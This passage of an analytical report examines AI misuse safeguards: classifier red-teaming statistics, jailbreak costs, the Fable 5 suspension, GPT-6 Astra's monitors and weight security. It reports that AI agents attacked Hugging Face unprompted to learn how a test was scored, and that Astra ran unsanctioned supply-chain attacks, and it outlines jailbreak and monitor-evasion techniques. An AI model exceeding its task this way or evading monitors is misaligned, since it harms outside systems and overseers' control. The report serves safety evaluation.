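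People did better in a later public challenge, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to get answers to all eight. These four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. An automatic grader also told them how good each answer was, which is help a real attacker would lack. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

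Jailbreaks tend to make a model less useful. Judging by Anthropic's scores for the challenge, the jailbroken answers contained about 70% of the detail of an unprotected model's. The true loss is probably smaller, since most participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, and on one question the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected ones. In a later test with hard science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Because the loss varies between attacks, attackers may find a jailbreak that reduces performance less.

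### The safeguards activated with Claude Opus 4

The classifiers that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 were smaller than those in the public challenge, and the company had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. Before the release, it tested them on several fixed sets of prompts. They stopped 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They also stopped 98.3% of attacks that people had used against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

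The classifiers blocked only 64.6% of one published set of questions about hazardous biology and 72.3% of another. But both sets exclude the most dangerous material, so blocking every question would have meant blocking too much.

Anthropic tested its repairs on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. After it trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half, the share of attacks that succeeded in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The result shows that a repair also works against similar attacks. However, the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the repaired classifier, and might have tried something else if they had.

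Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is a lot, because safeguards would then be unreliable for 9 to 18 days of a dangerous three-month project. The record so far is much better. In February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025, although more than 100 people a month were working on its bounty program, which by then paid up to $45,000. Investigators it hired had also found none for sale, though it admitted they might not have gained access to the right places.

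This is good evidence about attackers who search the internet for a ready-made jailbreak, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, because hobbyists have little reason to attack a filter that mostly blocks questions about weapons. Bounty hunters and outside red-teamers found some and reported them privately. Anthropic conceded that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped" but did not say how long.

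### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the classifiers stronger while using less compute. It first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute. The next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

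In the final version, a "probe" does the first screening by running a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Red-teamers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight questions. The table lists a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

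| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

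The final system clearly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain because testing found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If it were no more robust than the cascade, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one high-risk jailbreak about half the time. If it were no more robust than the older system, this would happen about 12% of the time.

Jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions also became rarer. Red-teamers found four against the older system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

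### How much effort experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. However, the effort required rose between two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly available jailbreak for biological misuse. For the second, an expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours.

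This fortyfold increase is the most widely applicable sign of progress, but it compares only two models, which the institute does not name and which may come from different companies. Progress was also uneven across types of harm and developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took the institute's team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours.

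More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, which is encouraging because companies can choose to do more.

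Some developers have since strengthened their protection against hacking too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies had cited for harms outside biology, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

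In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four developers' models under the same conditions, using an automated toolkit that combines known types of attack. It estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all domains and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Fable 5, and FAR.AI puts the cost of finding one at more than $14,000.

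These figures are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks, and it warns that passing its tests does not certify a model as secure.

### What a failed attack can prove

Developers can use a fixed set of prompts to check whether their safeguards still stop known attacks. The test is easy to repeat, so it is useful for noticing when a change has made the safeguards worse. But it does not cover attackers who adapt to the classifier by trying something else when an attempt fails. A system that stops 99% of the prompts may still have a weakness that an attacker can use every time after finding it once.

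xAI's results illustrate this. It said in 2025 that its model, even without filters, answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1% with a jailbreak, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A year later, FAR.AI needed $58 to break a newer Grok model in every domain it tried. The models differ, so the second result does not refute the first, but it shows how little the first could promise.

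Red-teaming by people who adapt is much better evidence, but a failed search doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. The 405 people whom Sharma and colleagues invited found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, and then four members of the public each found one against similar classifiers. Similarly, no one in the bounty program for the two-stage cascade answered all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did, with "substantial effort and automated tools".

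A failed search does put an upper limit on how easily testers can find a jailbreak. If testers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, and they find none in 1,736 hours, the true rate is probably no higher than one per 580 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most people who want to commit mass murder have neither that skill nor that patience. But the limit applies only to testers of similar skill. The UK institute's team, which has years of practice and its own tools, has often succeeded within a working day.

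Results also depend on how success is defined. Anthropic's strictest count requires all eight answers, while FAR.AI requires success on only three quarters of the requests in a domain. Someone can therefore announce a jailbreak that the developer refuses to count, which SecurityWeek reports happened shortly after Fable 5's launch. The strict definition is reasonable for a project that needs dozens of correct answers, but it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are if a few answers are enough.

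Davies observed that whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and concluded that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. Any measurement of the effort needed to break a safeguard therefore goes out of date, and a developer that stops testing after release soon won't know how strong its safeguards are.

### Whether the layers fail independently

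Adding a second safeguard helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two classifiers each miss 2% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, one attack in 2,500 gets past both, but one in 50 does if they miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Together, the probe and classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone. These results are a sound reason to combine different kinds of classifier.

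Even so, their failures cannot be fully independent. Anthropic trained the probe on labels from another of its classifiers, so the probe probably inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. All of the classifiers also rely on the same written list, so if the list omits a route to a weapon, none of them will have learned to block it. Anthropic says that many of the jailbreaks it has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses. It presents this as good news because one fix may close several gaps, but it also means that an attacker may get through several layers by exploiting a single weakness.

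Bounties and account bans should be more independent, because they can draw on people's reports or a user's identity. Bans lose some of that independence if a company relies on its classifiers' flags to decide whom to ban, because it then won't notice an attacker who evades the classifiers.

### Products and customers without the safeguards

Classifiers guard against misuse only in the conversations they screen. Anthropic leaves the stricter classifiers off some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, because it considers them too weak to help much with a weapon. It also exempts some customers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Users of the government version, who need a US security clearance, also work without the classifiers.

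These exemptions are reasonable if the vetting is good, since biologists and officials have legitimate uses for answers the safeguards block. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted them to individual employees of large organizations instead of whole organizations, so fewer people get access they don't need. But an attacker who steals an exempt user's credentials does not need a jailbreak. Anthropic requires exempt users to meet security standards and looks for leaked credentials. It rates this route as "unlikely, though not implausible".

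The classifiers can also be off by mistake, as they were for Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web reported that 133 million conversations went unfiltered over eleven months. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and more is known about them, so the danger was probably limited.

The timing is more troubling because the gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic's February 2026 report described regular tests for consistent blocking, and it stayed open until April. The tests sent identical prompts to Anthropic's own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that all three blocked the same content, but evidently could not reveal a channel Anthropic had overlooked.

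### The cost to legitimate users

The classifiers now refuse about 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in early 2025, but their table lists 0.073% for the older system they tested, so most of the improvement came before the new design. Compute is no longer a serious obstacle either. If the older system used about as much compute as the 2025 prototype, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

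The average refusal rate across all users understates how often biologists are refused, because most people never ask about viruses and those who do are mostly biologists. When Anthropic tested its quick repairs in 2025, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifiers blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each repair can raise this share if the company retrains only on attacks and not on more examples of harmless science. The probe in the new system, when used on its own, also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

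Filters can block harmless text by mistake. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post reported that Claude Opus stopped mid-sentence while describing how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reader suspected that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

Anthropic has accepted blocking much more legitimate work on Fable 5, its most capable public model. It launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also expects to block many techniques that security professionals use every day, such as developing an exploit to test a client's defences. As Anthropic explains, only the person's identity and authorization distinguish the legitimate case from the criminal one, and a classifier that screens text cannot reliably check either.

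Blocking a whole subject is easier than telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, so a broad block probably makes a model safer. But if customers in medicine or security leave for a competitor with weaker safeguards, the developer loses revenue and the public gains little protection. The obvious remedy is trusted access, which exempts approved users from the block, though an attacker might impersonate one of them.

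### What each developer discloses

Anthropic has published its attack results, block rates, repair times, false positives and several unflattering findings. It removes details that would help attackers and does not disclose how it protects models that run on partners' systems. OpenAI has also published evidence that Stein-Perlman found decent and outsiders have partly confirmed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that GPT-5 was better protected against weapons misuse than earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

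Google DeepMind and xAI published much less about their safeguards in 2025 than the other two developers did, though their safeguards might still have been good. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 make that harder to believe, because FAR.AI broke both companies' models for under $300, while the models from the two developers that had disclosed more withstood its attacks. Four companies are too few to show a general pattern, and FAR.AI tested newer models than the ones those disclosures covered. Still, a developer with strong safeguards can easily demonstrate their strength by letting outsiders attack them and publishing how long it took.

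## Two releases of 2026 that tested the standard: Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to October 2025, so a developer that releases a strong model has to expect flaws in its safeguards. Someone then has to decide which flaws are serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about this, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity, so a wrong decision would have more serious consequences.

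### Fable 5 at launch

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in its Project Glasswing program. It released Fable 5 to the general public with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

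Bounty hunters had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent it single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

Anthropic did not promise that this would last. It wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

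### The suspension

On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

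David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious.

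The report came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and so had a financial reason not to exaggerate. The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

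Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow and non-universal. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic said that recalling models over such findings "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. By Anthropic's standard, it was more worrying that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, as Anthropic had disclosed at launch.

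### What changed before Fable returned

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. Some US organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had left this out of its first statement. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Many less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

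This is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable was harmless, but weaker evidence that their technique was harmless. A dangerous technique can produce harmless results if its first users try it on easy problems. Ruling this out would require testing the technique on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but described no such test.

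Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic was right that other models offered the same help, the classifier made the public little safer and Fable less useful. Adding it makes more sense if the government doubted Anthropic's account or wanted to see that the company would act on a warning.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

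Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

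It also opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable, and said it was creating a team to monitor such channels around the clock. None of the four commitments specifies which flaws would justify another suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### Which jailbreaks count as failures

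No current model would pass a standard that required safeguards to stop every jailbreak. A developer could come closer by blocking more, as Anthropic did with Fable by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material in the margin. It classes such a jailbreak as minor, as distinct from a universal jailbreak or a narrow harmful one, which unlocks one dangerous behavior. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor.

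That classification is debatable. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The list includes exploit development, and Anthropic wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems closer to this than to routine defence. If so, the safeguard failed to block something it was meant to block, although the failure gave attackers nothing new. Sacks was judging whether the safeguard had worked, while Anthropic was judging what people gained by bypassing it.

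Requiring safeguards to stop only broad and reliable jailbreaks would be too lenient for hacking. A jailbreak that succeeded only once could still produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software, and that exploit could do enormous damage.

An attack method's reliability also matters less when the attacker can keep trying. If a method works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. The developer can prevent this by banning the account early enough, which is a reason to judge the classifiers and the bans together.

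A better test is therefore whether a flaw gives attackers a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, for an amount of time and money they would be willing to spend. By this test, Anthropic's evidence supports keeping Fable online in June, apart from the doubt about harder targets. A narrow jailbreak that produced one new exploit against hospital systems would count as a failure. But the test is hard to apply quickly, because the developer usually has the best evidence and the most to lose from a recall.

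### Scales for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the sum determines its provisional level. CNAS has proposed four criteria for the US government to use, which overlap with the scale's criteria on three questions.

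| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| Does it work in long conversations and multi-step tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |

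Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores, so Amazon's finding would presumably get a 0. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for instance if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. This covers the hacker who needs only one exploit, but only if the assessor chooses to raise the level.

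Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Because this comparison with existing tools measures marginal risk, a jailbreak of one developer's model can be rated less severe when a competitor's safeguards are weak. If a future Grok matched Fable's hacking ability and stayed as cheap to break as Grok 4.5 was in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak of Fable would get a low score however much of that ability it unlocked. The score would be correct about the added danger, but readers would learn little from it about how good Fable's safeguards are. Developers could avoid this by also reporting how much of the unprotected model's ability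 a jailbreak unlocks.

OpenAI already measures something similar. When testers report a jailbreak of Astra, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden help the jailbreak unlocks, and then how much skill the model loses while jailbroken. The company is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

A common scale will resolve few disputes if developers alone assign the scores. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own repair deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and choose a response in proportion to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. With such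 a process in June, the agencies could have checked Anthropic's main claim before the government decided whether to suspend Fable.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI's delay followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's August investigation, about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. Astra was not involved. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack.

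OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

Meanwhile, Astra's test results had raised a second concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which roughly means that the model can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, 27 days after that announcement. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but gave no original release date, so the length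 of the delay is unclear.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence for the rating. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to make the attack work on the official version. It also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and took control of the system within 12 hours.

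Outside tests also showed a large improvement, though they support the Critical rating less directly. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on challenges classed as hard rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the highest difficulty class. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

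### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI planned its protection against malicious users around three scenarios: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It assumed that attackers might split their work into harmless-looking steps across several accounts.

OpenAI therefore varies its safeguards by user. If an account looks risky, the company switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. It also monitors a longer stretch of these users' activity. Some classifiers examine Astra's internal activity while it answers. When they detect a likely problem, the system pauses its output until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

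Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task. However, OpenAI cannot pause some requests made through its programming interface, and harm may occur before the monitor reacts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes such a monitor less dependable.

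Four private firms tried to jailbreak the protected model with help that ordinary users lack, such as information about which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI does not state how many hours the firms spent, so readers cannot work out how rare jailbreaks are, although they can for Anthropic's newest classifiers.

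The protected Astra was also more cautious about biology than GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

### What the rise from 59% to 91.5% shows

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got unsafe help therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

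OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the product's classifiers and monitors. An attacker who gets past Astra's trained refusals still has to get past those safeguards, so the figure understates how well the whole system resists these particular attacks.

However, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates Astra's advantage. OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. It had also trained Astra to resist some of the same attacker models. To check that Astra's resistance extended beyond them, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but the 91.5% figure combines both halves.

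Because the prompts were fixed, the figure also doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to break the model. OpenAI ran another test in which attackers adapted over several turns and Astra had to withstand every attempt. Astra again did better than its predecessors, and this result is more relevant to real attackers, but the test also left out the production safeguards.

In the fixed test, Astra was weakest on cybersecurity, the only area in which its abilities are rated Critical. It refused more than 97% of the biological attacks. On cyber conversations from ordinary use, its average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. The new training seems to have improved Astra's resistance to jailbreaks more than its judgement about ordinary cyber requests.

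### How much now depends on the safeguards

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, without their safeguards. Each model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed, with no human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a comparable real network would probably be harder to attack. Still, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Based on this test, OpenAI could have argued that Sol was not capable enough for such an attack, but it has to rely on safeguards for Astra.

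Trusted access shows the same dependence for legitimate users. OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, relaxes some of Astra's cyber restrictions. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Its completion rate on tasks that simulate an attack to test a system's defences rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The program does not remove every restriction, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

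These gains help defenders, who often need a working exploit to decide which flaw to fix first. They also make a Daybreak account worth stealing. OpenAI gives members the relaxed settings only if they turn on extra account security. It began with a small group of testers and plans to extend access to more organizations and to individuals who verify their identity.

Anthropic divides access by subject. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, while Anthropic's planned program for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A thief who stole a biologist's account would therefore not get the model's full hacking ability. Unauthorized access is a real risk, since people used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

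### Problems found after release

One of the malicious operations that Anthropic had disrupted by August 2026 involved a model at least as capable as Fable or Mythos.

A problem found since Astra's release concerns the model's own conduct. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model stuck on a very hard task would attack outside systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the cases, and Astra never did. But on September 28, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The results are compatible because the tests offered different opportunities for harm, but Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test did not predict its behavior in the institute's simulations.

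## Stolen weights, open weights and insiders

A hosted model's classifiers run on the developer's servers, so someone who has copied the weights can run the model elsewhere without the classifiers. The developer also can't monitor that person's conversations or ban their account. The copied model keeps its trained refusals, but a little further training usually removes them. So even a classifier that takes an expert 100 hours to break gives no protection against an attacker who has the weights. This is why the third condition for a credible plan requires safeguards to cover every route to the capability.

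Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND also cites leaked models from Meta and Mistral, at least one of which ranked among the strongest then available.

### RAND's five security levels

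RAND interviewed specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and, for a state, seizing the building. It then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
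|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
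| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in production use, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because weights are so large. If the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. Text answers to users are tiny by comparison. But the experts disagreed sharply about this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

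They disagreed even more about the top levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are therefore useful for comparing companies, but reaching one does not guarantee that a company can stop the attackers listed for that level.

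### What the developers claim

Anthropic has made the most specific claim. In 2025 it described itself as highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including attempts by "organized cybercrime groups" and "corporate espionage teams", according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. These are SL3 attackers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to keep meeting this goal but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

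Anthropic has also disclosed the most about its security methods. In October 2024, it published a list of planned controls, including temporary access to the weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. When it activated its stricter protections in May 2025, it announced early limits on outgoing data. Outsiders can tell from a list like this that a company has thought about the right problems, but not how well the controls work.

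The other companies had said much less by August 2025. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but did not specify which attackers it could stop. Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly above Security Level 2 (SL2). Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which he found entirely believable but too weak for a model that might help extremists build biological weapons. Google DeepMind has since raised its recommendation to SL2+.

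xAI claimed that its security would stop "a motivated non-state actor". Stein-Perlman thought this very implausible, because even Google did not claim as much and xAI offered no evidence. On the day of the claim, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of its users' conversations with Grok. That kind of mistake does not expose weights, but it is a bad sign about how carefully the company handles sensitive data.

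Some labs may also not follow basic security practices. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A lab that allows this does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2.

Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for the models of 2025, mainly because criminals might steal and publish the weights. He thought that real assurance would require SL5, but that no company should be the only one to pay for it while less careful competitors rushed ahead. He also pointed out that the companies avoid discussing a two-step route, in which a state steals the weights, which later reach extremists through a sale, a leak or careless storage. In that case, a company that worries only about terrorists still needs protection against states.

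Anthropic's plans suggest that such protection is still some way off. The company thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its scaling policy recommends security around SL4 for such models. But its target date for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security that such a system would need.

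### The insider exclusion

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the release had to meet. The only insiders the standard had previously not required protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or state-compromised.

Anthropic explained the change in its policy's changelog. It was concerned about biological scenarios in which many people had access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. It therefore reasoned that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal a model would make little difference to the risk.

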